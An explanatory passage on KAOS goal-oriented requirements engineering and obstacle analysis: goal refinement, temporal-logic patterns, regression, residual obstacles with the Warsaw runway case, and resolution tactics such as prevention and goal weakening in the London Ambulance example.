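# Obstacle analysis and goal-oriented requirements engineering for anticipating failures

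## Goals, requirements and domain assumptions in the KAOS method

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with the purposes a system should serve, the functions and constraints that follow from them, and how these relate to a precise description of the software. In goal-oriented requirements engineering, analysts start by writing down what the whole system, including its people and devices, should achieve. They break each statement into smaller ones until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each. They also record their assumptions about the world. In obstacle analysis, they ask how these statements could turn out to be false, and revise them before anyone writes code.

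Obstacle analysis developed within KAOS, a method that Anne Dardenne, Axel van Lamsweerde and Stephen Fickas presented in 1993 in *Goal-Directed Requirements Acquisition*. The name stands for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", according to van Lamsweerde's 2003 lecture slides, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*. Colin Potts introduced the concept of an obstacle in 1995. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, by van Lamsweerde and Letier, gave it a logical definition and a set of techniques in 2000.

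Van Lamsweerde recounts in *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* that John Mylopoulos's group in Toronto developed goal models independently of KAOS in the early 1990s. The group's i* framework (pronounced "i star") maps which agents in an organisation depend on which others for goals, tasks and resources. It relies more on qualitative judgement and less on proof than KAOS does. The Goal-oriented Requirement Language (GRL), a later notation that draws on i*, became an International Telecommunication Union standard in 2008.

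### How software can meet its specification and still fail

Some software failures are programming errors. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine as an example, then turns to failures in which the hardware works and the program satisfies its specification, but the result is not what anyone intended.

To see how that can happen, consider where purposes lie. The customer for a lift system wants the car to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. Floors, cars and passengers belong to the environment, and the program never touches most of it. It has contact only with a narrow band of events and states that it shares with the environment, such as the motor switch and the sensors in the shaft. So there are three things to describe. R is the condition that the customer wants to see come true in the environment. S, the specification,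 is a condition on the shared events and states alone, which a programmer can implement without knowing anything about lifts. D collects the facts about the environment that hold whatever the program does. The specification is good enough when

D, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from D and S together. (Jackson writes E, for environment, in place of D.) He worked out the framework with Pamela Zave, notably in their *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* of 1997. In Zave's summary the environment is not the most important thing about requirements but "the only thing".

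D must contain every fact about the environment that the deduction needs. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* adds that the statements must be consistent with one another. Otherwise the test would be worthless, because anything follows from a contradiction.

In Jackson's lift example, the sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and a quarter of an inch above it. A rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor cuts out. The program therefore starts the motor upwards and switches it off when the sensor comes on, so the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear in the winding gear lets the car coast for 12 inches, the program behaves exactly as before and would pass every test against S, but passengers face a step of nearly four inches.

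The domain assumptions D can also be false from the start. Van Lamsweerde's example is an automatic handbrake that should release if and only if the driver wants to start. The controller cannot sense what the driver wants, but it can read a variable for the measured engine speed. The designers therefore assume that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, the pedal raises the engine speed, the sensor detects the rise, the software sends the release command, and the actuator frees the brake. Software performs only one of these steps. On a hot day, the air conditioning can switch itself on and raise the engine speed, releasing the handbrake when the driver does not want to start. Van Lamsweerde suggests that a mistake of the same form may have been behind a serious incident in Warsaw, where an Airbus A320 landed in the rain. The braking logic may have been based on the assumption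 that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, which is false when the aircraft is aquaplaning.

### Goals, agents and refinement

KAOS keeps this relation but divides its parts more finely and, confusingly, renames them. KAOS calls Jackson's "requirement" a *goal*, which states what the whole system, including the people and devices around the software, should achieve or maintain. An *agent* is any human, device or program that can take responsibility for a goal. Large goals need many agents. Safe rail transport, for example, depends on the on-board controllers, the tracking system, the station computers and the passengers.

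*Refinement* breaks a goal into subgoals. In an AND-refinement the subgoals together suffice for the parent goal, while an OR-refinement lists alternatives that each suffice alone. Refinement stops at *leaf goals*, which are fine-grained enough to assign to a single agent. A leaf goal assigned to the software being built is a *requirement*, which is close to Jackson's S. A leaf goal assigned to an agent in the environment is an *assumption*, which the software cannot enforce. (Later writing on KAOS often uses "expectation" instead; *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model* (Matulevičius and Heymans, 2005) records the change of name.) A *domain property* is a descriptive statement about the world that holds whatever the software does, such as a physical law or the fact that a train door is either open or closed.

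KAOS thus divides Jackson's D into assumptions and domain properties. Analysts can negotiate a goal, weaken it or assign it to someone else, but they cannot do this with a domain property such as a physical law. Assumptions about people are also negotiable, because an organisation can write procedures for its staff, even though no program can make staff follow them.

Van Lamsweerde illustrates refinement with a meeting scheduler that has to know when the participants are free. An OR-refinement of this goal lets the system ask them by email, read their electronic diaries, or fall back on defaults such as working days only. The email option has an AND-refinement into three leaf goals: the scheduler sends the request, the participant replies, and the communication network works. Only the first is a requirement on the software, and the other two are assumptions. The diary option would need different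 assumptions, such as that the diaries are accessible.

An AND-refinement into subgoals G₁ to Gₙ is complete when

{G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

where Dom is the set of known domain properties and ⊨ means that the goal G holds in every case where everything on the left holds. The same test extends to a whole model: the requirements are complete if, with the assumptions and the domain properties, they entail every goal. It also has a converse use, which van Lamsweerde credits to a paper by Yue from 1987. A requirement that plays no part in the proof of any goal is not pertinent, and its author should explain what it is doing there.

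### The ambulance goal

Van Lamsweerde and Letier's main example is a dispatching system for the London Ambulance Service, whose real system failed in 1992. One of its goals, *AmbulanceMobilization*, is that for every answered call about an incident, the service mobilises within 3 minutes an ambulance that can reach the scene within 11 minutes. "Mobilised" means that the ambulance has a crew and its destination is the place of the incident, and this definition is a domain property.

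Analysts find related goals by asking WHY the service should mobilise an ambulance and what else the resulting parent goal requires. The parent goal is that an ambulance intervenes at the scene. It also requires a second subgoal, that an ambulance mobilised at most 11 minutes away arrives within 11 minutes. This subgoal is an assumption because the crew is responsible for it. If both subgoals are met, an ambulance reaches the scene within 14 minutes of the service answering the call, but up to 11 of those minutes are outside the control of any dispatching program.

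HOW does the service mobilise an ambulance in time? This question leads down to three subgoals:

- *IncidentFiled*: there is a record of the incident.
- *AmbulanceAllocated*: the service picks an ambulance for it.
- *AllocatedAmbulanceMobilized*: the ambulance picked is the one that gets its crew and destination.

Analysts then ask the same question about each of these. Sensible allocation depends on accurate ambulance locations, so providing them becomes a leaf goal of the automatic vehicle location system. Mobilisation orders can be printed at the ambulance station or sent to a terminal in the vehicle, and each method has its own leaf goals.

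Analysts identify some goals quite late, when somebody asks WHY about a technical detail that everyone had accepted. Van Lamsweerde, in the 2001 survey *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, which shares its title with the later slides, calls it a common misunderstanding that the work proceeds from the top of the goal tree to the bottom.

### Goals in temporal logic

Words are enough for much of this. KAOS also has an optional formal layer, in which a goal becomes a formula that is true or false of a *history*, a sequence of states of the whole system at successive moments. The operators that matter most are these:

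- ○P: P holds in the next state; ●P: P held in the previous one.
- ◇P: P holds now or at some later time; □P: P holds now and at all later times.
- P U Q: Q comes about at some point, and P holds until then.
- P W Q: P holds until Q comes about, or for ever if Q never does ("unless").

A subscript sets a deadline, so ◇≤3m P means that P holds at some point within 3 minutes. P ⇒ Q abbreviates □(P → Q), which means that at every moment, if P holds then Q holds.

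Most goals fit one of a few patterns, in which C stands for a current condition, T for a target condition and N for a new condition.

| Pattern | Form | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve | C ⇒ ◇T | whenever C holds, T follows sooner or later | the train makes progress |
| Maintain | C ⇒ T, or C ⇒ T W N | whenever C holds, T holds (in the second form, it continues unless N occurs) | the doors stay closed while the train moves |
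| Avoid | C ⇒ ¬T, or C ⇒ ¬T W N | whenever C holds, T does not (with the same proviso) | two trains are never on the same block of track |

A fourth pattern, Cease, is Achieve with the target condition negated. The distinction is useful because an Achieve goal requires the system to produce some behaviour, whereas Maintain and Avoid goals restrict what it may do.

The ambulance goal is an Achieve goal with a deadline. For every call *cl* and incident *inc*,

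Responded(cl) ∧ About(cl, inc) ⇒ ◇≤3m ∃a (Mobilized(a, inc) ∧ ●(Available(a) ∧ TimeDist(a.Loc, inc.Loc) ≤ 11))

The formula means that whenever the service has responded to a call about an incident, an ambulance *a* is mobilised for that incident within 3 minutes, and in the state just before mobilisation *a* was available and at most 11 minutes away. The ● is presumably there because an ambulance stops being available when it is mobilised. Once the three subgoals also have formulas, showing that they suffice becomes a proof obligation, since together they must entail the formula above.

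### Which agent can take on a goal

Suppose a customer wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Jackson points out that no program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because the shared events don't identify who pressed the button or who left. The customer's wish is a sensible goal, but it cannot be assigned to the controller.

*Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) defines when an agent can realise a goal. Each agent has a set of variables that it monitors and a set that it controls. A goal is *realisable* by an agent if some rule for setting the controlled variables, based only on the past and present values of what the agent monitors and controls, produces exactly the histories that the goal allows. The paper's example is a pump that keeps water out of a mine. The goal "when the water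 is high, the pump motor is on in the next state" is not realisable by the pump controller, because the controller monitors a high-water signal rather than the water itself and controls a switch rather than the motor. "When the high-water signal is on, the switch is on in the next state" is realisable. Meeting the original goal then also requires leaf goals for other agents, namely that the sensor gives its signal when the water is high and that the motor obeys the switch.

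A controller that cannot observe the water level could still guarantee that the switch is on whenever the water is high, by never switching it off. Such a controller satisfies the goal but rules out many histories that the goal permits. Because of the word "exactly" in the definition, the goal therefore does not count as realisable by that controller.

A goal fails to be realisable by an agent, Letier and van Lamsweerde prove, if and only if at least one of five things is true:

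1. It mentions something that the agent can neither monitor nor control.
2. It constrains something that the agent does not control.
3. It makes present action depend on future values of what the agent observes.
4. Some possible condition outside the agent's control makes it impossible to meet.
5. It sets no limit on delay, so that the agent could put off acting for ever without breaking it at any particular moment.

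The last item disqualifies every Achieve goal of the form C ⇒ ◇T, because it sets no deadline. Adding one, such as the 3 minutes in the ambulance goal, fixes that defect but not the other four. When a goal fails the test, analysts refine it further, often by splitting off a claim that some sensor or person reports the world accurately. Such claims are easy to overlook when they are implicit in a larger goal. Stating them as leaf goals with a named agent makes them explicit, so that someone can question them.

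### Over-ideal goals

Even if a refinement is complete and every leaf goal has an agent able to realise it, the system will still fail when the crew gets lost or the sensor sticks. The entailment guarantees the goal only if the statements on its left-hand side are true, and first drafts of those statements tend to assume that everyone behaves as expected. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call such goals and assumptions over-ideal because they are likely to fail from time to time, when people, devices or programs act in ways that nobody provided for.

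An obstacle is a condition that can occur in the domain and would make a goal fail. For example, a scientific journal's reviewing system may have the goal of getting reviews back within four weeks, along with an assumption that reviewers are reliable, but often they are not. The meeting scheduler depends on participants reading their email, which they may not do. A control system should raise an alarm whenever conditions are abnormal, but data can be missing, a device can break, or somebody may have turned the alarm off on purpose. For the ambulance goal, the dispatcher may choose a vehicle that is too far away, take too long to choose, or be confused about where the incident is.

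Programmers have long had techniques for handling exceptions, but Van Lamsweerde and Letier object that these are applied too late, after someone has decided what the software will do and what it will leave to people and devices. A programmer who discovers that ambulance crews ignore printed orders can add a warning message, whereas an analyst who discovers this before the goals are settled can ask whether the order should go to the station at all, or whether the crews should decide which ambulance leaves.

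## Deriving obstacles from a goal: the logic and the limits of completeness

Anyone might think of failures such as late reviewers and lost crews. In *Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering*, Van Lamsweerde and Letier (1998) aimed to derive failures from the wording of a goal, so that the list would depend less on who compiled it. Their longer 2000 paper added a full treatment of completeness and many more patterns.

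### The definition of an obstacle

Take a goal G and the set Dom of known domain properties. A condition O is an *obstacle* to G if

- {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G (obstruction), and
- {O, Dom} ⊭ false (domain-consistency).

Obstruction means that G fails if O occurs, given the known properties of the domain. Domain-consistency means that O can occur without violating those properties. Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate the need for consistency with a device that must raise an alarm whenever it is running and the pressure is too low. Suppose an analyst proposes as an obstacle that the alarm stays silent when pressure is low during start-up, and that at some point the device is both starting up and running with low pressure. This would defeat the goal, but the device is never in its start-up and running modes at once, so it cannot happen and nobody needs to guard against it.

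A candidate obstacle can be consistent with Dom and still be impossible in reality, because Dom contains only what somebody has written down and may omit the fact that rules the obstacle out.

Most KAOS goals begin with an implicit "always", so their negations begin with "at some time". A single late ambulance is enough to falsify the ambulance goal. Analysts consider how often an obstacle occurs separately, when they decide whether to address it.

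A set of obstacles O₁ to Oₙ is *domain-complete* for G if

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

Ruling out every obstacle in a complete set guarantees that the goal is met. Analysts who have such a set can stop looking for more obstacles. They need one most for safety and security goals, while a minor goal may justify only a partial list.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend looking for obstacles to leaf goals. Obstacles to a high-level goal are also high-level, and it takes a lot of refinement to reach circumstances precise enough to judge whether they could occur. It is also easier to refine what people want than what they don't want. The level of detail then depends on the choice of agents. Dividing the work among more narrowly defined agents reveals more specific obstacles but takes more effort.

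### Regression

The basic technique is *regression*, a form of backward reasoning with precedents in AI planning. For an Achieve goal C ⇒ ◇T, analysts take these steps:

1. Negate the goal. This gives ◇(C ∧ □¬T): at some time C holds, and T does not hold then or at any later time.
2. Find a necessary condition N for the target, in other words a domain property of the form T ⇒ N.
3. Replace ¬T with ¬N. This gives the candidate obstacle ◇(C ∧ □¬N).
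4. If the result is still too vague, look for a necessary condition of N and substitute again.

Step 3 works because T ⇒ N is equivalent to ¬N ⇒ ¬T. If N never holds, T never holds either, so the new formula implies the old one, which was the negation of the goal.

One goal of the meeting scheduler is that people attend the meetings they are supposed to attend. For every participant *p* and meeting *m*,

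Intended(p, m) ∧ Informed(p, m) ∧ Convenient(p, m) ⇒ ◇ Participates(p, m)

Its negation is

◇ ∃m, p (Intended(p, m) ∧ Informed(p, m) ∧ Convenient(p, m) ∧ □¬Participates(p, m))

So at some time there is a person who should attend a meeting, knows about it and finds it convenient, but never takes part. This gives no hint of a cause. The analyst therefore looks for something that must be true if a person takes part. One such condition is that the meeting takes place and suits the person:

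Participates(p, m) ⇒ Holds(m) ∧ Convenient(p, m)

Substitution turns the last part of the negated goal into

□(¬Holds(m) ∨ ¬Convenient(p, m))

The same formula also requires the meeting to be convenient, but only at the start, so it does not contradict itself. After that, at each moment either the meeting is not taking place or it does not suit the participant. This can happen in two ways. The meeting may never take place, which van Lamsweerde and Letier call *MeetingPostponedIndefinitely*, or it may suit the participant at first but not when it happens, which they call *LastMinuteImpediment*. Under a further domain property, a meeting is convenient only if its date and location both fit the participant's constraints, so the impediment divides into a problem with the date and a problem with the location.

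The analyst can then return to the negated goal and try another necessary condition. To take part, a person must have the right date in mind:

Participates(p, m) ⇒ ∃M (Beliefₚ(m.Date = M) ∧ m.Date = M)

Substituting the negation of this condition yields an obstacle in which the participant never has a correct belief about the date. Its name is *ParticipantBelievesWrongDate*, although the formula also covers a participant who has no date in mind. Refining the obstacle further yields causes such as an organiser sending out the wrong date or a participant confusing two dates.

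Obstacles derived by regression are guaranteed to obstruct the goal, as long as the domain properties are true. This condition matters even in this small example. The formal derivation assumes that anyone with an impediment will be absent, but people sometimes attend meetings that don't suit them, so an impediment only makes absence likely.

Regression does not guarantee domain-consistency, so analysts have to check each candidate separately, either with a verification tool or by describing a plausible sequence of events in which it occurs. It does not guarantee completeness either, because it derives an obstacle from each known necessary condition but does not reveal necessary conditions that nobody has written down. Regression is also laborious. *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, a 2012 paper by Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues that automated obstacle generation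 by a different route, notes that regression had no tool support and appeared hard to implement for the full logic.

### Obstacle trees and fault trees

Repeated regression produces a tree with the negated goal at its root and more specific obstacles below. Some branches are alternatives, each sufficient to cause the obstacle above, while others cause it in combination. In an example from van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, an ambulance gets lost when it is in an unfamiliar area and its satellite navigation is not working.

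This is very close to a fault tree, which safety engineers build by starting from an undesirable event and working back through combinations of causes. They usually work informally, in discussion with experts. In obstacle analysis, the goal model supplies the starting points, one for each leaf goal, and every refinement must pass a logical test. Other researchers have generated fault trees automatically from state-machine models, but that method requires a complete description of how the system operates, which does not yet exist when analysts are working on the system's goals.

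Some refinements need no domain knowledge. A statement of the form "A if and only if B" can fail in two ways: A holds without B, or B holds without A. Van Lamsweerde applies this to the handbrake designers' assumption about the accelerator, which fails if the engine speed rises without the driver pressing the pedal, or if the driver presses the pedal and the speed does not rise. Logic guarantees that these are the only two cases, but finding their causes, such as the air conditioning, requires domain knowledge.

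### A library of patterns

To spare analysts most of the formal work, van Lamsweerde and Letier collected common derivations into a library of patterns and proved each one once, using the verification tool STeP. An analyst finds a pattern that fits the goal and fills in the conditions. These are four of the patterns for an Achieve goal C ⇒ ◇T:

| Pattern | Domain property | Obstacle | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
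| One-step regression | T ⇒ N | ◇(C ∧ □¬N) | T needs N, and N never holds |
| Milestone | C ∧ ◇T ⇒ (¬T W M) | ◇(C ∧ □¬M) | T cannot come before M, and M never comes |
| Starvation | T ⇒ P | ◇(C ∧ □(¬T U ¬P)) | T needs P, and P keeps failing before T can happen |
| Non-persistence | C ∧ ◇T ⇒ P W (P ∧ T) | ◇(C ∧ (¬T U ¬P)) | P must last until T, and P stops first |

Starvation can occur even when every agent behaves normally. Suppose a reader requests a library book, but another reader always borrows the returned copy first. The reader can get the book only when a copy is available, and this condition holds from time to time. One-step regression would miss this case because it covers only cases where a necessary condition never holds.

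The milestone pattern applies to the goal that participants tell the scheduler when they are free. They cannot respond to a request before it reaches them, so one obstacle is that the request never arrives. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also give an extended version of the pattern with a second obstacle, in which the request arrives but the participant still does not answer. They proved that the alternatives in such extended patterns are mutually exclusive and complete, given the domain property in the pattern. The proof is sound, but the set is complete because one alternative covers every case in which the milestone is reached and the goal still fails, so analysts still have to find out why a participant might not answer.

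The proofs also don't establish that the statements analysts put into a pattern are true. For the goal that a mobilised ambulance at most 11 minutes away arrives within 11 minutes, van Lamsweerde and Letier use non-persistence twice. The ambulance must stay mobilised for the incident, so one obstacle is that somebody retracts the mobilisation on the way. They also state, as a domain property, that the remaining travel time keeps decreasing until the ambulance arrives, so another obstacle is that it stops or goes in the wrong direction. Taken literally, this property is false. An ambulance five minutes away can wait twenty seconds at a junction and still arrive well within 11 minutes, so stopping does not by itself make the goal fail. The obstacle is worth listing, but it needs a qualification about how long the delay lasts.

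### Informal heuristics

Analysts can also use rules of thumb instead of formulas. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest considering three obstacles when an agent has to monitor or control something to meet its goal: the information is unavailable, it arrives too late, or the agent believes something false.

They divide false beliefs further by cause. The information may have been wrong at the source, corrupted by another agent, or correct once but now out of date. The agent may also have drawn a wrong conclusion, or confused two things of the same kind, two values, or two units. In aviation, an important special case is mode confusion, where pilots lose track of what the cockpit software is doing. Similar rules cover resources (unavailable, late, out of order, or the wrong one) and messages (undelivered, corrupted, or delivered to the wrong place or at the wrong time).

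These rules do not guarantee that a suggested condition would defeat the goal or that the list is complete. But they take little effort to apply, and an analyst using them would probably have found "participant believes wrong date" without any temporal logic. They also work when Dom is nearly empty, because they are based on experience with other systems.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier compare their obstacle heuristics to the guidewords of HAZOP, the hazard and operability study. HAZOP came from the chemical industry, where a team goes through a plant design and asks what would happen if, for example, there were no flow, more flow or reverse flow. The obstacle heuristics are more specific than the guidewords because they refer to elements of the KAOS model, such as what an agent monitors or which category a goal belongs to.

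### The runway example and the residual obstacle

Van Lamsweerde and Letier explain the limits of completeness with an example that Jackson based on a real aircraft incident. The goal is that reverse thrust is enabled when the aircraft is moving on the runway. It has an AND-refinement into two leaf goals:

- MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning (assumption)
- WheelsTurning ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled (requirement)

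The assumption fails if ◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning). To find out how this could happen, the analyst looks for necessary conditions for the wheels to turn. Suppose that Dom contains three:

- D1: WheelsTurning ⇒ WheelsOut
- D2: WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬WheelsBlocked
- D3: WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬Aquaplaning

D3 is equivalent to Aquaplaning ⇒ ¬WheelsTurning, so the analyst can replace ¬WheelsTurning with Aquaplaning in the negated assumption. The same step with D1 and D2 gives two more obstacles:

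- O1: ◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsOut)
- O2: ◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsBlocked)
- O3: ◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ Aquaplaning)

Is the list complete? Van Lamsweerde and Letier have a completion procedure for such cases. The analyst forms a residual obstacle, in which the goal fails although none of the listed obstacles is present:

O\* = ◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning)

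The next step is to check O\* against the domain properties. D1 to D3 do not rule it out, since they state only what the wheels need in order to turn. Ruling it out takes a further property:

- D4: MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning ⇒ WheelsTurning

If D4 is in Dom, then O\* is impossible and O1 to O3 are domain-complete. Otherwise, O\* stays on the list and the analyst tries to refine it into specific causes.

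The set of O1, O2, O3 and O\* is complete in either case, because O\* stands for every other way the assumption could fail. The difficulty is replacing O\* with named causes or justifying its removal. Removing it requires a statement like D4, which amounts to saying that there are no other causes. The list can be proved complete if D4 is true, but the proof provides no evidence that D4 is true. If nobody has thought of a fourth way for the wheels to stay still, a team may well accept D4 and call the list complete.

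### What happened at Warsaw

The accident usually linked to this example offers a test of D4. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died. According to the official report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online, reverse thrust depended on weight compressing the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, not on the wheels turning. Compressing each shock absorber took at least 6,300 kg. Wheel speed mattered for the wheel brakes and was an alternative condition for releasing the ground spoilers, the wing panels that help slow the aircraft.

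The aircraft was banked to the right to counter a crosswind, and its right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The automatic systems released the spoilers and reverse thrust only then, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that. The nine-second delay came from the bank and from the high speed, at which the wings were still carrying too much of the aircraft's weight. Aquaplaning also reduced the braking once the aircraft was rolling.

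During those nine seconds, D4 was false. The aircraft was moving along the runway with its wheels out, and its left wheels stayed still because they were in the air, not because they were blocked or aquaplaning. A team that had accepted D4 would have discarded O\*, and with it the condition that delayed the braking. D4 could be defended by saying that an aircraft on one landing gear is not yet "moving on the runway", but then the goal would not have applied while the crew were trying to brake.

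The example is for teaching and doesn't have to match the real aircraft. Regression also works better if it starts from the real design, where the assumption would be that an aircraft moving on the runway has both shock absorbers compressed. This requires both gears to be on the ground and each to bear enough weight. Negating these conditions gives two obstacles, "one gear is still in the air" and "the wings are still carrying the weight", which is what happened at Warsaw. These obstacles are easy to see in hindsight, but neither requires obscure knowledge of aircraft. Whether analysts would have found them depends on whether they had written down the right assumption.

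### Can analysts elicit what is missing?

Van Lamsweerde and Letier acknowledge that completeness is relative to what is known about the domain, but they argue that Dom does not have to be rich at the start, because regression helps to fill it. An analyst who has no property of the form T ⇒ N can ask an expert what is necessary for T. If an expert rejects a candidate obstacle as impossible, the reason may be a domain property that was missing from Dom.

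This is a good reason to use the method, because "what must be true for the wheels to turn?" is easier to answer than "what could go wrong?" But the answers are necessary conditions, and completeness depends on a sufficient one. An expert can list ten things the wheels need without knowing whether there is an eleventh. The residual obstacle at least lets analysts ask the expert directly how the wheels could still not be turning when they are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. If the expert has no answer, there may be none, or nobody may have met the case yet.

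In the lecture slides of *Risk-Driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde (2012) considers the goal that a train stops at a stop signal. He asks whether the train is sure to stop if the driver is responsive, the signal is visible and the brakes are working. In the same year, Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues demonstrated their tool on a simplified version of this example with two necessary conditions, a responsive driver and a visible signal. The tool produced the two corresponding obstacles, and they reported the pair as domain-complete. Brake failure is missing because nobody had included brakes in the domain description.

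Regression can only combine conditions that already appear in Dom. If Dom has no term for an aircraft with one landing gear off the ground, no sequence of substitutions will produce that term, although O\* still covers the case implicitly.

There is some evidence that the techniques find more than informal inspection does. Potts had identified 17 obstacles for the meeting scheduler by exploring scenarios. Van Lamsweerde and Letier derived all 17 formally and found about a dozen more. However, they already knew Potts's list, and comparing two lists cannot reveal obstacles missing from both. Their derivations for the ambulance system were also incomplete. When Alrajeh and colleagues applied their tool to that system, it generated all the obstacles that van Lamsweerde and Letier had derived by hand, plus others.

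Analysts do not always need to name the causes of an obstacle. For the goal that the automatic vehicle location system reports ambulance positions accurately, van Lamsweerde and Letier obtained the obstacle just by negating the goal. Finding its causes would have required detailed knowledge of the device, which they did not have. They stopped there because a team can decide how to handle inaccurate positions without knowing why they occur. Knowing the causes might lead to a better remedy, such as a more reliable device. But a remedy that responds to the failure itself, such as having crews confirm their position by radio, can also work for causes nobody imagined, provided those causes do not also disable the radio.

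## Resolving an obstacle: prevention, goal weakening, restoration and other tactics

After listing the obstacles, analysts must decide what to do about each one. A *resolution* changes the goals, the assignment of goals to agents, or the domain so that an obstacle disappears, becomes rarer or does less harm. Van Lamsweerde and Letier compiled tactics for finding resolutions, and several of these tactics resemble techniques for fault-tolerant programs.

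### Eliminating, reducing or tolerating an obstacle

By definition, an obstacle makes a goal fail and can occur in the domain. Tactics that eliminate an obstacle make one of these two statements false.

*Goal substitution* replaces the vulnerable goal with another way of meeting its parent. If participants don't keep their electronic diaries up to date, the meeting scheduler can ask them by email when they are free, so the diaries no longer need to be up to date. *Agent substitution* keeps the goal but assigns it to another agent. If a participant never answers the emails, a secretary may be able to answer instead.

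*Obstacle prevention* adds a goal that the obstacle never occurs. Analysts then refine this goal like any other, so "nobody forgets the meeting" becomes a requirement that the scheduler sends a reminder. Some obstacles can occur only after another condition has lasted for a while. For example, if an intruder must go unnoticed for ten minutes before corrupting any data, detecting every intrusion within ten minutes prevents the corruption.

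*Goal weakening*, which the KAOS literature also calls deidealization, rewrites the goal so that it no longer fails when the obstacle occurs. *Domain transformation* changes a fact that the analysts took as given. For example, if people can join a meeting by video, its location no longer makes it inconvenient.

*Obstacle reduction* makes the obstacle rarer, often by giving people a reason to behave differently. Libraries fine late borrowers, and some transport companies reward crews who arrive on time. Reorganising the work can have the same effect. Ambulance crews get lost in unfamiliar areas, so a service can divide the city into districts and send each crew only to incidents in its own district. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also count this as goal substitution, so the categories overlap.

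The remaining tactics tolerate the obstacle and specify what should happen when it occurs. *Goal restoration* requires the goal to be met again. For example, if a reviewer loses a paper, the journal sends another copy. *Mitigation* limits the consequences. In *weak mitigation*, the system meets a weaker version of the goal, as when participants with a last-minute impediment notify the organiser, so that everyone either attends or is excused. In *strong mitigation*, it still meets a parent of the failed goal. If too much water flows into a mine, the goal of limiting the flow fails, but an alarm and an evacuation can still meet the parent goal that no miner drowns. Analysts can also choose to do nothing if the consequences are minor.

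Five of these tactics have a logical form. O is the condition that makes the goal G fail, and the table omits the opening "at some time" from O and "always" from G. For weakening, the goal is C ⇒ ◇T and E is an extra condition.

| Tactic | New or changed goal | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | □¬O | O never occurs |
| Weakening | C ∧ E ⇒ ◇T, or C ⇒ ◇T ∨ ◇E | the goal covers fewer cases, or accepts more outcomes |
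| Restoration | O ⇒ ◇G | whenever O occurs, G holds again sooner or later |
| Weak mitigation | O ⇒ G′ | whenever O occurs, a weaker version of G holds |
| Strong mitigation | O ⇒ H | whenever O occurs, a parent goal H of G holds |

No agent can realise the restoration goal as it stands, because it sets no deadline. Van Lamsweerde and Letier intend G to hold again reasonably soon, and analysts have to decide how soon.

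### An order taken by the wrong ambulance

One leaf goal in the London ambulance model is that the ambulance named in a mobilisation order is mobilised when the order is printed at a station. An obstacle is that another crew takes the order and leaves instead. Unless somebody reports the switch, the dispatchers' records are then wrong about both vehicles. According to van Lamsweerde and Letier, poor handling of this obstacle caused many of the failures reported in 1992.

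Mitigation leaves the switch in place and corrects the records. The new goal is that the system has a correct record of which ambulance went. Its two leaf goals are that the crew tells the radio operator and that the operator updates the vehicles' status. This takes little effort, but it relies on a report from a crew that has just departed from procedure.

Prevention requires that no ambulance leaves without its own order. Someone at the station could enforce this, or an automatic system could stop a vehicle from leaving unless its on-board data terminal has received an order. The same goal helps prevent two ambulances from going to one incident. However, an automatic barrier would also hold back the right ambulance whenever its terminal failed.

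Crews can take each other's orders because the printed order gives the location of the incident. Domain transformation would prevent this by showing the location only on the terminal inside the assigned vehicle, so another crew would not know where to go. Van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that this change would be risky if the terminals are likely to break down.

Under goal substitution, an order no longer names a vehicle. It goes to the station, and the crews decide which ambulance leaves. This also substitutes an agent, since the crews take over a decision from the dispatching system, and transforms the domain by changing what an order specifies. The obstacle disappears because crews can't take the wrong ambulance when none is specified.

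Reduction would use rewards or penalties to change what crews do.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier do not apply restoration here. It would be a poor choice because its logical form requires the assigned ambulance to be mobilised after all, which would send a second vehicle to an incident that already has one. Analysts still have to judge whether each resolution suggested by the logical forms makes sense.

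### How weakening one goal changes others

Goal weakening is among the most frequently used tactics, according to van Lamsweerde. Weakening a goal may leave the refinement it belongs to incomplete, even if the change looks small.

Take the meeting scheduler's goal that people attend the meetings they are supposed to attend. One obstacle is that a participant hears about the meeting too late. Van Lamsweerde and Letier weaken the goal by replacing its condition *Informed* with *InformedInTime*, which means that the participant has known about the meeting since at least N days before it:

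Intended(p, m) ∧ InformedInTime(p, m) ∧ Convenient(p, m) ⇒ ◇ Participates(p, m)

The goal no longer covers people who hear late, so late notice can't make it fail.

The original goal had a sibling, which was that everyone who should attend is at some point informed and finds the meeting convenient. Together, the two goals supported a parent goal about attendance. Now there is a gap between them. Somebody who receives the invitation the evening before satisfies the sibling, but the weakened goal does not apply to that person. To close the gap, analysts copy the new condition into the sibling:

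Intended(p, m) ⇒ ◇ (InformedInTime(p, m) ∧ Convenient(p, m))

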